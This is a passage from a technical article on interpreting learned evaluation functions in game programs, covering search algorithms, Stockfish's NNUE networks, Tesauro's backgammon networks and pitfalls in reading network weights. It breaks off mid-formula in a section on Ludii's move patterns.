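# Interpreting learned evaluation functions in game-playing search

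## How a game program searches, and what an evaluation function does in it

An evaluation function takes a position in a game such as chess, Go or backgammon and returns a number for how good that position is for one side. Game-playing programs look ahead through possible moves, score the positions they reach with this function, and choose the move with the best outcome that the opponent cannot prevent. For decades programmers wrote most evaluation functions by hand, so anyone could read the code to find out why a program scored a position highly. Strong programs now learn their evaluation functions from very large numbers of positions and store what they learn as unlabeled numerical weights. Interpreting such a function means working out which pieces and patterns affect its score, whether these match ideas that human players use, and how the scores determine the program's moves.

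Game programs have combined look-ahead with evaluation since the field began. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, traces this approach to Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on chess and to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which already adjusted its own weights through self-play (games against itself). TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the 1990s, used a neural network as its evaluation function and looked only two plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player). Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, had about 8,000 hand-designed chess features built into hardware and searched up to 330 million positions a second. In 2016 AlphaGo combined deep networks with search and surpassed the best human Go players. Its successor AlphaZero then learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without learning from human games.

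### Why the look-ahead has to stop

In principle, a chess program could do without an evaluation function by following every line to the end of the game, where the rules give the result, and reasoning backwards from there. In practice, there are too many lines. White has 20 legal moves at the start of a game, and middlegame positions usually offer more. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine that regularly wins the engine championships, put the practical limit of a complete search at 8 plies (single moves by either side), maybe 10. With 30 moves in every position, a tree ten plies deep ends in about 590 trillion positions. Scoring them all would take nearly two weeks at 500 million positions a second, a speed that Stockfish 18 exceeds on the best hardware. Reaching the end of a game would usually require a much deeper search, since a game of forty moves a side lasts eighty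 plies.

A game program stops its search early and uses an evaluation function to estimate the value of the positions where it stopped. The ideal estimate would be the result of the game under perfect play from that position. Schmid points out that a program with these exact values could play perfectly by looking only one ply ahead. Real evaluation functions only approximate these values, and searching a larger tree with them generally gives better moves, although no theorem guarantees it.

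### Backing up scores, and alpha-beta search

Suppose White has two moves, A and B, and Black has two replies to each. The program scores the four resulting positions, the leaves of the tree, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) from White's point of view.

| White's move | Black's reply | Score of the leaf | Value of White's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | a1 | +30 | +30 |
| A | a2 | +50 | |
| B | b1 | −20 | −20 |
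| B | b2 | +400 | |

Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, so A is worth +30 and B is worth −20. White chooses the larger value, so the root of the tree, which is the position on the board, is worth +30. The +400 doesn't affect the result because Black will not allow it. This procedure is called minimax, and it works the same way on a tree of any depth, alternating between maximum and minimum from the leaves up to the root.

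The four leaf scores are static scores, which the evaluation function computes from a position as it stands, without looking ahead. The +30 at the root is a searched score. The two kinds of score can differ greatly. If White's queen has just taken a rook that a black pawn protects, a function that only counts material, with the usual 5 points for a rook and 9 for a queen, credits White with 5 points. One ply of search finds the recapture, which turns the gain into a loss of 4. Chess software normally displays a searched score beside the board, so that number is poor evidence of what the evaluation function itself has learned.

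In the example, the searched score at the root is the static score of a single leaf, a1, and the other three leaves were used only in comparisons. Adding 100 centipawns to every leaf would raise the searched score but leave the choice of move unchanged. A property that contributes equally to every leaf therefore has no effect on the current choice of move, however large its contribution to the static score.

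Alpha-beta search gets the same answer with less work by skipping lines that cannot change the choice. Once the program knows that A is worth +30, it turns to B and finds that reply b1 leads to −20. Black can hold White to −20 or less after B, so B is already worse than A and the program never scores b2. The program carries two bounds down the tree. Alpha is the score that the maximising player can already secure elsewhere, and beta is the corresponding score for the minimising player. The program abandons a position as soon as its value must fall outside these bounds. The saving depends on the order of moves. If the program had looked at b2 first, the +400 would have given no reason to stop, and it would have had to score all four leaves. With good ordering, alpha-beta search can examine as few as roughly the square root of the number of positions in the full tree. For the ten-ply tree above,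 that is about 24 million positions, which the same hardware can search in a twentieth of a second.

Stockfish also makes cuts that are not guaranteed to preserve the minimax result. According to its developers, it drops branches that look poor, searches doubtful ones to a shallower depth, and extends important ones, such as checks, beyond the nominal depth. They measure the effect by the effective branching factor, the number of positions searched raised to the power 1/depth. For Stockfish 15.1 this falls to about 1.5 at high depths, which means some 640 million positions at depth 50. Because of these cuts, the engine sometimes overlooks a short forced mate that plain minimax would have found at a much lower depth. A missed mate may therefore be caused by the search, so an investigator should check the static scores along the line before attributing it to the evaluation function. Stockfish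 18 also adjusts static scores during the search according to patterns found in that same search, so the score the search uses can differ from the network's raw output.

### Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine with the same design, use a different kind of look-ahead called Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). The search tree begins with only the root and grows one position at a time. In each round, the program starts at the root and follows the most promising move at every position until it reaches one it has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position once. The program then passes the value back along the path to the root, averaging it into the record of each move and reversing its sign at each ply, because what is good for one player is bad for the other. After thousands of rounds, it plays the move it has visited most often.

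"Most promising" has an exact meaning. Pálsson (2024), in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, gives AlphaZero's rule, which is to follow the move with the largest value of

Q(s,a) + C P(s,a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here s is the position and a is a legal move in it. Q(s,a) is the average of all values that the search has returned through the move so far. P(s,a) is the move prior, the probability that the network gives the move before any search. N(s) counts the visits to the position and N(s,a) counts the visits to the move. C sets the weight of exploration relative to the average value. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports that in Leela, C grows slowly with the number of visits, and an unvisited move receives a preset value in place of Q.

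The second term is a bonus for moves that the search has visited relatively few times. A move's bonus shrinks as the move is visited and grows slowly while other moves are visited, because N(s) rises and the move's own count doesn't. The bonus is also proportional to the prior, so an unvisited move with a prior of 0.4 gets forty times the bonus of an unvisited move with a prior of 0.01. The priors therefore largely decide where the visits go early in a search. If a move keeps receiving a steady share of the visits, its bonus falls roughly as one over the square root of N(s), and Q becomes the dominant term.

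An MCTS score means something different from an alpha-beta score because it averages over many positions, whereas minimax returns the score of one leaf. A single strong reply by the opponent therefore lowers the MCTS score only gradually, as visits shift towards that reply. The name "Monte Carlo" is misleading for Leela, because it comes from earlier Go programs that estimated a position by simulating games from it. Leela relies on its network instead, and scores only checkmates and rule-based draws exactly.

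### Two outputs that can disagree

The selection rule uses two learned outputs. The value, which feeds into Q, estimates how good a position is, and the move prior determines which moves the search explores first. A network can get one right and the other wrong. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which Leela's network, without search, ranks a wrong move first, although an intermediate layer had already ranked the right move first. In 97.0% of these puzzles, the same network's value output gives a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move it ranks first. When the researchers ran the search that Leela uses in training, the right move received 93.1% of the visits on average. The puzzles were selected as hard cases, so these figures do not measure how often value and prior conflict in ordinary play. They do show that a study of the priors alone would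 have found the network's mistakes but missed that its values usually favored the right move.

Stockfish's network has no such second output. It produces a value only, and the engine orders its moves by other rules.

### Three kinds of evaluation function

The simplest kind is a weighted sum of input features, which are properties of the position such as "white knight on f3" or the number of safe squares open to the pieces:

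V(s) = w₁c₁(s) + w₂c₂(s) + … + wₙcₙ(s)

Each c measures one feature and each w is its weight. A programmer can set the weights by hand, or a program can learn them, as Samuel's did through self-play. Stockfish's former hand-written evaluation was a weighted sum of this kind. Pálsson lists its thirteen terms: material, imbalance (a bonus for combinations such as a pair of bishops), winnability, passed pawns, mobility, king safety, threats and space, and one term each for pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. The developers tuned these terms with large numbers of test games. A weight means little without the range of the feature it multiplies. All thirteen terms have a weight of exactly 1.0, but the scaling is inside the terms, so material can run to thousands of centipawns, king safety to hundreds, and most of the rest to less.

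Stockfish dropped this evaluation in version 16.1, released in February 2024. From 2020 until then, the developers had kept it unchanged alongside a neural network, hoping it might suggest new inputs for the network or the search. In a July 2023 note, reprinted in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele* (2023), they wrote that this hope "did not materialize" and that the old code made up roughly a quarter of the program. Researchers still use older versions as a ready-made set of measurements of human chess concepts. Sandmann and colleagues, for instance, took theirs from Stockfish 8.

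The replacement is an NNUE, an "efficiently updatable" neural network that came to chess from shogi. It is small enough for an ordinary processor to evaluate in under a microsecond, and it takes advantage of the fact that a move changes only a few of its inputs. Pálsson puts the immediate gain at 80 points on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength. The developers use supervised training, in which they give the network positions with target scores and adjust its weights to reduce the error. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes the first targets as the scores of millions of positions after a search of moderate depth. The network's static score therefore imitated a searched score, and some of its apparent positional judgement may be compressed tactics. For the current version, released in September 2026, the Stockfish team used hundreds of billions of positions,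 all rescored by a strong Leela network, so a quirk found in today's NNUE could have come from Leela.

The version also matters because Stockfish 16.1 added a second, smaller network for easily decided positions, which Stockfish 19 removed. Anyone studying a version with both networks needs to find out which one scored the position.

Large networks with value and policy outputs make up the third kind. The network takes a position and returns a value v together with a probability for every legal move, the priors. Pálsson compares the scale on which the two designs work: AlphaZero evaluates about 20,000 positions for each move it plays, and Stockfish about 20 million. The Leela network in the study by Sandmann and colleagues has 15 layers and about 95 million parameters. It learned from self-play games in which MCTS, guided by a Leela network, chose the moves. For each position in AlphaZero's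 training games, the procedure reduces

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a penalty on large weights. In the first term z is the final result of the game, so the value learns to predict results. In the second, π(a) is the share of the search's visits that went to move a, and p(a) is the prior the network gave it, so the priors learn to predict where the search will spend its effort. Better priors improve the next search, which in turn supplies better targets. Leela follows the same scheme, with separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss in place of a single v.

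### What the score is measured in

Stockfish reports scores in centipawns, but the unit is no longer tied to the value of a pawn. According to a developers' note in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022), a position needed a score of 113 centipawns for a 50% chance of winning in June 2020, and 167 by July 2022. The developers then redefined the scale so that 100 centipawns means a 50% chance of winning in games of Stockfish against itself at a fixed time limit, and they refit it as the engine improves. After the refit of 1 September 2026, described in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), an advantage that used to read 78 centipawns reads about 100, and a score of zero at the reference amount of material corresponds to a draw in 98.7% of games. Scores from different versions cannot be compared without a conversion, and the network's raw output is in a separate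 internal unit. Some displayed scores do not come from the network. For example, Stockfish reports values near 200 pawns when it reaches an endgame that stored tables list as won.

AlphaZero's value is an expected result, between −1 for a certain loss and +1 for a certain win. Leela computes the equivalent as the probability of a win minus the probability of a loss. A value of 0 can therefore describe either a certain draw or a position that both sides are equally likely to win, and these can be distinguished only by looking at the separate probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. The choice of unit also affects any measurement of a feature's importance. An extra knight may add several hundred centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) to the evaluation of a position that is already won, yet hardly change the expected result.

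### Methods for interpreting an evaluation function

In the broad sense, a feature visualisation is any picture that shows what an input feature or an internal feature responds to or contributes, such as a chessboard shaded by the weight of a knight on each square. An internal feature is a pattern that a network has learned to detect and represents in its hidden layers. In the narrow sense, common in research on image networks, the term means an input constructed to activate a feature strongly.

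Attribution divides the score of one position among its pieces or squares. A surrogate model is a simple, readable model fitted to reproduce a network's outputs. A probe is a small model trained to detect a named concept, such as king safety, from the network's hidden activations. Ablation removes a piece, a feature or a component to see what changes. A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but testing whether the output depends on that information requires an intervention such as ablation.

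The choice of method depends first on whether the question is about one position or the whole evaluation function. Pálsson illustrates this with the queen, whose importance in a single position is a local question and whose average value to the engine is a global one. The choice also depends on whether the question is about the function's inputs or its internals, and whether it is about the static score or the searched score.

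| Question | Positions | What to examine | Score | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which pieces raise or lower this score? | One | Inputs | Static | Attribution |
| What is a knight worth on average? | All | Inputs | Static | Reading the weights, or a surrogate model if the network is too large |
| What does this part of the network detect? | All | Internals | Static | Feature visualisation |
| Does the network represent king safety? | All | Internals | Static | Probe |
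| Does the output depend on this piece or component? | One or all | Inputs or internals | Either | Ablation |
| Why did the program play this move? | One | The search tree | Searched | Tracing values and move priors through the tree |

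## Reading the weights of small evaluation networks

Training changes only the weights of an evaluation function, so the most direct way to find out what the function has learned is to look at them. This works well for a weighted sum, where each weight affects the score separately. It is harder with a hidden layer, because the weights feeding into that layer affect the score only through other weights. Backgammon researchers studied both cases around 1990, using networks small enough to print on a page. Chess programmers now draw similar pictures of networks with millions of weights, and the mistakes that the backgammon work revealed are still easy to make.

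### A backgammon network without hidden units

In backgammon, each player moves fifteen men around a board of 24 points according to the roll of two dice, and the first to take all of them off the board wins. A player with two or more men on a point has "made" it, and the opponent cannot land there. A man alone on a point is a blot. If the opponent hits it, it goes to the bar in the middle of the board and has to start again.

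Tesauro and Sejnowski (1988), in *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*, trained networks on 3,202 positions, each with a dice roll. Tesauro, a strong player, scored some of the legal moves in each position from −100 for the worst move to +100 for the best. The networks learned to score moves, so their inputs described the board before and after the move. In play, the program scored every legal move and chose the highest, with no further look-ahead.

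In one of these networks, the researchers connected 651 inputs directly to the output, so an input with a positive weight can only raise the score and one with a negative weight can only lower it. They published the weights as a Hinton diagram, a grid with one square per weight. Squares are white for positive weights and black for negative ones, and larger squares mark weights of greater magnitude. The lowest 24 rows, which contain 552 of the weights, represent the points of the board. Each of these rows has 23 columns: five for the number of Black men on the point before the move, five for the number of White men, twelve for the ways the move can change the number of White men, and one for the probability that Black will hit a White blot there. The rows above represent the men on the bar, the roll, and features the researchers computed from the position in advance.

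This layout makes regularities in the weights visible. Tesauro and Sejnowski saw a great deal of structure in the columns and concluded that the network had learned to treat a particular number of men on a point, or a particular kind of change, as good or bad wherever on the board it occurred. Each point has its own weights, so the design did not force this result, and the network must have learned it from the examples. Among the precomputed features, the most heavily weighted seemed to be the number of points made in White's inner board (the last quarter of the journey) and the total exposure of blots.

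The researchers' win rates give this last finding some support. A network with hidden units but without the pre-computed features won 41% of its games against Gammontool, a program from Sun Microsystems, while the best network with the features won 59%. The features therefore mattered as a group, although this does not establish that those two mattered most. A network with no hidden units is easier to read but won 50%, so the best network's hidden layers had learned something useful that a diagram like this cannot show.

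### An input that stood for two ideas

A weight can be a fair summary of the training examples and still produce bad moves. Tesauro and Sejnowski noticed that their networks tended to pile men on certain points, particularly White's 5 point (point 20 on the board). In one position with a roll of 5 and 1, the network moved one man from point 4 to point 9 and another from 19 to 20. Most people would have moved both men from point 4. The network's move was bad because it reduced White's chances of making further points in the inner board.

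The researchers traced the habit to one input in the code for each point, which they called unit 12. This input was on whenever a move changed the number of men on the point and left at least two there. The move could either make the point, which is very valuable on point 20, or just add a man to a point that White had already made. Examples of the first kind gave the input a large positive weight. The network then added the same bonus for moves of the second kind, and this bonus could outweigh the penalty for badly placed men elsewhere.

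Giving "making a point" its own input fixed the problem. With the new coding, the network stopped stacking men on point 20, chose a better move in the example position, and played significantly better overall.

Someone who saw only the large weight on unit 12 would probably have concluded that the network valued making the 20 point. That conclusion is only half right, and the bad moves came from the part it leaves out. To avoid this error, a reader can list the situations that turn an input on and count how often each occurs in the training data. The researchers worked from the moves back to the weights. They called the analysis of weights "an exceedingly difficult problem" and wrote that they had gained much of their insight by playing against the networks. In a 20-game match, a network with 48 hidden units beat Tesauro 11–9, but it made at least one serious blunder in nine of the games,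 and its mistakes fell into recognisable categories.

### Two hidden units out of forty

In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Tesauro (1992) trained a new backgammon network without a human teacher. It estimated the chances of each result from a given position and learned by playing both sides. The training method, temporal-difference learning, moves each estimate towards the estimate for the next position and, at the end of the game, towards the actual result. The inputs contained no backgammon concepts. Each point had four inputs for each color: one for a single man, one for two men, one for three, and one that counted any men beyond three. Six more inputs covered the bar, the men already off the board and the side to move, for a total of 198.

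The best network had 40 hidden units and trained on about 200,000 games, which took two weeks on a workstation. It won 66.2% of its games against Gammontool. The best network that Tesauro had trained on a human expert's choices used the same inputs and won 59.4%.

Since no one had supplied any features, Tesauro looked in the hidden units for features the network had learned. He drew the input weights of each unit on a grid like the earlier one and published two of the grids. Both units raised the estimate of Black's chances. In the first, the weights on Black's blots and points were negative and grew steadily along the board. Men that Black had taken off counted in Black's favor, and men that White had taken off counted against Black. Tesauro interpreted this unit as a detector for Black's lead in the race to finish. The second unit had strong positive weights for points made in Black's home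 board and for White men on the bar, positive weights for White blots, and negative weights for points White held in Black's home board. All of these affect whether Black can attack successfully, so he called the unit an attack detector.

The two grids contain 396 of the 7,920 weights between the inputs and the hidden layer, and Tesauro chose which two to print. He wrote that a knowledgeable player could interpret "some of this structure" as useful features, but he gave no count. The grids are good evidence that self-play can arrange weights to match a familiar backgammon idea. However, they only weakly support any general account of how the network judges positions, because the other 38 hidden units may follow no such idea or may counteract these two.

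The network's play only partly matches the labels. Tesauro described its style as running and tactical, and found it good at blitz attacks, but it played the late race rather badly. On a set of 248 racing positions, it chose the expert's move about 65% of the time, substantially less often than networks he had trained only on races. His even smaller networks for the very end of the game suggest a reason. A simple count of the remaining distance gives accurate estimates far from the finish, but becomes inaccurate when only a few men remain. The race unit, with its steadily growing weights, seems to compute such a count.

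Testing the label "race detector" would take two further experiments, neither of which Tesauro reports. One is to compute the unit's output over a few thousand positions and see whether it rises with Black's lead and stays constant when the position changes but the lead does not. The other is to hold the unit at its average output and check whether the network's new mistakes occur mainly in races.

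### How an NNUE computes a score

Stockfish's first NNUE, from 2020, has the same general design as Tesauro's network but over a thousand times as many weights, nearly all in the first layer. The Chess Programming Wiki's page *Stockfish NNUE* and cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* describe the calculation in detail.

Each input pairs the square of a king with the type and square of another piece, such as "own king on g1, own knight on f3". The other piece can be one of ten types, five for each side, on any of 64 squares, which makes 640 combinations. An unused input left over from shogi brings this to 641 for each king square, so there are 64 × 641 = 41,024 inputs in total. The program describes every position twice, once from each king's side of the board, and uses the same weights both times. In each description at most 30 inputs are on, one for every piece except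 the kings.

Every input has a column of 256 weights, one for each neuron in the first layer, so this layer has 256 × 41,024 = 10,502,144 weights. To compute the layer for one king, the program adds up the columns of the inputs that are on, plus a constant for each neuron. It keeps a running sum while it searches. When a knight moves from f3 to e5, the program subtracts the column for f3 and adds the column for e5. A capture requires one more subtraction. If the king moves, the program has to rebuild that king's sum, because every input in it includes the king's square. According to cp4space, updating the sum takes about a tenth as much computation as adding up all the active columns again.

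The remaining layers are tiny by comparison.

| Layer | Numbers in | Numbers out | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running sums | up to 30 active inputs for each king | 256 for each king | 10,502,144 |
| First hidden layer | 512 | 32 | 16,384 |
| Second hidden layer | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Output | 32 | 1 | 32 |

The program puts the 256 numbers for the side to move first, followed by the other 256, and clamps each one to the range 0 to 127. The two hidden layers divide their results by 64 and clamp them in the same way. The program divides the final output by 16 to get a score in the engine's own unit. The inputs leave out castling rights and possible en passant captures, so no weight can reflect them.

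Later versions added a second route from the pieces to the score. In the Stockfish source code of 2025, each input has eight extra weights that bypass the hidden layers and go straight to the output. The program uses one of the eight, depending on how many pieces are left on the board. This route amounts to a table of piece values by square, but the values can't be interpreted alone, because training adjusts both routes together and only their total has to match the target score. A low value for a knight in the table may mean that the hidden layers add more for the knight. Estimates of a piece's value in an NNUE therefore start from the network's final scores, using methods that belong with fitted formulas.

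The same code keeps eight sets of the later layers and again selects one by the number of pieces, so a first-layer neuron can raise the score in the middlegame and lower it in the endgame.

### What has changed in Stockfish's network

By 2025 the first layer had grown from 256 neurons to 3,072. That November, the developers added threat inputs, which they describe in a note in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025). Each threat input stands for two pieces on particular squares and is on when the first piece attacks the second, as in "White knight on f3 attacks black pawn on e5". The developers kept the inputs that pair a king with another piece.

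The developers have revised the inputs several times since. In February 2026 they removed those for attacks on a king, which saved 13 megabytes, and the smaller network passed tests checking that it had not lost strength (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726*, 2026). Two weeks later, they had also removed all the other threat inputs that involved a king (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260218-0458*, 2026). According to Stockfish's *Releases* (2026), the first layer had become much narrower since threat inputs were introduced, so the developers could double the next layer from 16 units to 32. In April they added inputs for a pawn that has another pawn directly in front of it (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260402-1832*, 2026). The current release, Stockfish 19, uses the sixteenth version of the architecture, which drops more redundant threat inputs and adds new ones for pairs of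 pawns.

Threat inputs make some of what the network has learned easier to find. An attack by a knight on a pawn now has its own column of weights, whereas earlier networks had to compute it from separate inputs for the two pieces. But a picture of the weights for "black pawn" on each square is now less complete, because part of the pawn's contribution depends on the weights for pieces that attack it or that it attacks.

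The second, smaller network scored positions with a large difference in material until May 2026, and it never had threat inputs. The note on its removal, in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260504-0632* (2026), mentions a game in which the engine seems to have misjudged a fortress (a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break) because every position in it went to the small network. Someone reading only the main network's weights could not have explained that mistake.

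### Drawing first-layer weights as chessboards

In the first layer of an NNUE, most weights correspond to a piece on a particular square, so it is natural to plot them on a chessboard. The usual picture has one board for each combination of neuron and piece type, and the color of each square shows the weight for that piece there.

1. Load the weights from the training file if there is one. The file that comes with an engine holds rounded integers, with a different scale in different layers.
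2. Pick a neuron and a piece type, and lay out the 64 weights as a board. Check how the program turns the board for Black. The first Stockfish NNUE rotated it by half a turn, so that a white king on g1 shared its weights with a black king on b8.
3. If the inputs depend on the king's square, fix the king on a common square such as g1, or draw a separate board for each king square.
4. Leave out squares that the piece can never occupy, such as the first and last ranks for pawns. Training has no examples from which to set those weights.
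5. Use the same color scale for every board, with a neutral color at zero. If each board has its own scale, a neuron with tiny weights looks as vivid as the strongest one in the network.
6. Where the neuron's output weight is negative, reverse the sign of the whole board. One color then always means that the piece raises the score.

Shawn Xu, an engine programmer who later worked on Stockfish's threat inputs, posted pictures of this kind in August 2024. In *Visualization of a NNUE*, each picture covers one piece type and contains 1,024 small boards, one for each neuron in the hidden layer. The first showed white bishops, and later ones showed pawns, knights, rooks and queens. Xu then redrew the bishop picture on a common scale from red (negative) through white to blue (positive). Another version reversed the sign for neurons with negative output weights.

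The reversal makes sense when hidden neurons connect directly to the output. In Stockfish's own network, a neuron's effect passes through further layers and its sign can depend on the position, so a board drawn from that network has no single correct orientation.

Another forum member asked whether the program could also show a single chess position. Xu replied that it once could, but that he had removed the function "due to underwhelming results". He briefly restored it to post two pictures for a well-known test position. He did not explain further, but the network's arithmetic suggests a possible reason. A position activates only about thirty inputs, so each neuron's board has a few scattered colored squares, and the neuron outputs only their clamped sum. Dividing up the score of one position requires attribution methods that start from the output.

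Networks with king-dependent inputs need much larger images. The script in *Analyze Stockfish NNUE weights* (ddobbelaere, 2020) plots the first Stockfish NNUE and gives each neuron a panel of 128 by 304 pixels, with one pixel for every combination of king square, piece type and piece square. The 256 panels fill an image of nearly ten million pixels. The script also lists neurons as dead if none of their plotted values exceeds 10, on a color scale that runs to 64. Such a list is useful before closer study because a faint pattern in a dead neuron has little influence on the score.

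The most detailed account of how these weights look on a board is Lombardo's (2024) University of Buenos Aires thesis, *Feature set analysis for chess NNUE networks*. Lombardo trained networks with 768 inputs, one for each piece type, color and square, and found that the weights of most first-layer neurons followed the way the pieces move. In his main example, the large weights for rooks lie along one file and one rank. Other neurons have diagonal or knight-move patterns.

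These pictures led Lombardo to test whether adding an input for each rank, file and diagonal would help, on the idea that the network had to learn "a rook somewhere on this rank" from eight separate inputs. He trained every variant four times, because identical training runs had differed by as much as 30 Elo points, and had the resulting engines play each other. With all the new inputs, the error on unseen positions fell by about 2%, from 0.003134 to 0.003067, but the engine lost 59 Elo points. He attributed the loss to the extra time the new inputs take. The small drop in error suggests that the network was already getting most of this information from the original inputs. The experiment does not show how much the line-shaped neurons contribute to the score, because measuring that would require removing them.

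### How weights mislead

As with Stockfish's hand-written terms, a learned weight has to be read together with the range of its input. In Tesauro's 198-input network, most of the inputs for a point are either 0 or 1, but the fourth counts the men beyond three. With seven men on a point, that input equals 4, so its weight is multiplied by 4. Two squares of the same size in the picture can therefore represent quite different effects. A simple correction is to multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its input over a large sample of real positions. This also shrinks the weights of inputs that are almost always on or almost always off.

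Correlated inputs cause a subtler problem, because many different sets of weights can produce the same scores. In Tesauro's small networks for the end of the game, for example, when a side has all its men in its home quarter or off the board, seven inputs describe them, one for each of the six home points and one for the men already off. If these inputs are plain counts, they always add up to fifteen. In a network with no hidden units, one could then add 0.2 to all seven weights and subtract 3 from the constant term without changing any score, though some squares in the Hinton diagram might go from black to white. Only the differences between the seven weights are informative, so the sign of a single weight can't support a claim such as "the network dislikes men on the 3 point".

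Chess inputs are rarely tied together so exactly, but the history of the threat inputs shows the same effect. In the version of November 2025, an investigator could have plotted the weights of the inputs for attacks on a king and found sensible patterns. The network retrained without those inputs was no weaker in tests, so the information must have been available elsewhere or of little use. A large weight therefore shows that this particular network uses an input, but a network trained without that input might play just as well.

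Later layers can cancel or reverse what the first layer appears to do. Suppose a neuron's running sum is −40 and a knight move adds 30, raising it to −10. The clamp turns both values into 0, so the move does not change the score through this neuron. Had the sum been 20, the same move would have raised the neuron's output to 50. Whether a weight affects the score therefore depends on the rest of the position. Recent Stockfish networks also multiply first-layer neurons in pairs, so a neuron has no effect while its partner is at zero. Even an active neuron does not always push the score in the same direction. In the first Stockfish NNUE, it feeds 32 units that each feed another 32, which makes 1,024 routes to the output for each king, some of which raise the score while others lower it.

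One way to combine the routes is to multiply the weights along each route and add the products, ignoring the clamps. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) calls the results expanded weights. For the first Stockfish NNUE, the calculation is W₃W₂W₁, where W₁ is the matrix of weights into the first hidden layer, W₂ is the matrix into the second, and W₃ is the row of output weights. The product gives one number for each of the 512 clamped values.

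Voss and colleagues found in an image network that expanded weights can be near zero even when two neurons are strongly connected. Some of that network's neurons detect the boundary between a finely textured area and a smooth one, whichever side the texture is on. A texture detector two layers earlier excites such a neuron in one case and inhibits it in the other, and the two effects cancel in the expanded weights. The expanded weight of a chess neuron that responds to an open file could also be near zero if the file helps White in some positions and Black in others. To avoid this, one can calculate the weights for one position at a time and leave out every unit that the clamp holds at 0 or 127, but the result is valid only for small changes to that position.

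People also tend to look at the largest weights, as Voss and colleagues did. They point out that a long tail of small weights remains and that nobody knows how much of the network's behavior it explains. In an NNUE, the tail could easily matter because the running sum adds as many as thirty columns, and thirty weights of 5 add up to more than a single weight of 100. Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, which is one reason researchers break up the activity of large networks into sparse features instead of reading neurons one by one.

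Tesauro's end-game networks show how much of a score can be irrelevant to the choice of move. Their estimates of the probability of winning were off by around 10%, although the best move is often less than 1% better than the next one. The networks still played well, and Tesauro inferred that most of the error was the same for all moves from a given position and cancelled out. Similarly, some of the most prominent weights in a picture may belong to inputs that hardly vary between the available moves. Comparing the inputs before and after typical moves shows which inputs these are.

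Finally, a large enough collection of boards will contain convincing patterns by chance. A rook on an empty board attacks 14 squares wherever it stands. If the signs of the weights were random, the probability that all 14 had the same sign would be 1 in 8,192. A network with 1,024 neurons and 12 piece types has 12,288 boards, each with 64 squares on which to center a cross, so random signs would produce about 96 complete crosses of one color. Trained weights often vary smoothly from one square to the next, which makes accidental lines more likely. A few attractive examples picked from thousands of boards could therefore be accidental. Chance would not explain Lombardo's claim if it really holds for most neurons, since in a network with 512 of them, random signs would produce only about eight crosses among all the rook boards.

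One control is to shuffle the weights within each board, mix the shuffled boards with the real ones, and ask a chess player who does not know which is which to label the patterns. Another is to retrain the network from different random starting weights and check whether the same kinds of neuron appear. A third is to vary the training method. In August 2026, the Stockfish developers changed the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, mainly so that training would use fewer resources. The network's sparsity, the share of zeros that lets the engine skip part of the calculation, fell from over 60% to about 50–52%. The developers write in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026) that the exact cause is unclear. The earlier figure nevertheless depended at least in part on the choice of optimiser, so it would have been a mistake to explain it by the nature of chess alone.

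## Reading board patterns that steer the search

The weights in the last section score positions, but MCTS also needs move priors, which can also come from a readable function. Soemers, Piette and Browne built one for Ludii, a system that can play over a thousand board games from descriptions of their rules. In *Biasing MCTS with Features for General Games* (2019), each input feature is a small pattern around a move, such as "the stone lands between two enemy stones", and each pattern has one weight. The weights only determine which moves the search explores first. To score positions, the program plays mostly random moves to the end of the game and averages the results.

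### From patterns to move probabilities

For a position s and a legal move a, each pattern φ equals 1 if it matches and 0 if it does not. The program adds up the weights θ of the matching patterns:

f(s,a) = θ₁φ₁(s,a) + θ₂φ₂(s,a) + … + θₙφₙ(s,a)

It then turns the totals into probabilities, with the sum below running over all legal moves b:

P(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / Σ exp f(s,b)

P takes the place of the network's prior in AlphaZero's selection rule.

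In Hex, two players place stones on hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Two of a player's stones form a bridge if they are not adjacent but share two empty neighbors. If the opponent takes one of these cells, the player can connect the stones by taking the other. A pattern for intruding into a bridge requires two enemy stones next to the new stone and an empty cell on the far side of them. If there are 50 legal moves and no pattern matches any of them, each has a probability of 0.02. If the intrusion pattern is then added with a weight of 2 and matches one move, that move counts exp 2 = 7.39 and the other 49 count 1 each, so its probability rises to 7.39/56.39 = 0.131 and each of the others falls to 0.018. While these moves are unvisited, the search gives the intrusion 7.4 times the exploration bonus of any other move. With a weight of −2, the intrusion's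 probability would instead fall to 0.003.

A pattern's weight has meaning only in comparison with the other legal moves, so a pattern that matches all of them has no effect. The weight also reflects how often the search visits a move more than how good the move is, because training fits P to each move's share of visits, as in AlphaZero. MCTS makes some of those visits for exploration by design, and these also affect the weights.

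### Growing patterns from pairs

Training starts with patterns that have a single condition on a cell at most two steps away, in addition to whatever the rules require of a legal move. After each game of self-play, the program combines two existing patterns into a new one. It samples 30 positions from recent games and calculates, for every legal move, the error between the policy's probability and the search's share of visits. Any two patterns that match the same move at least once are candidates, and the program picks the pair with the highest

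score = |r_error| × (1 − |r_overlap|)

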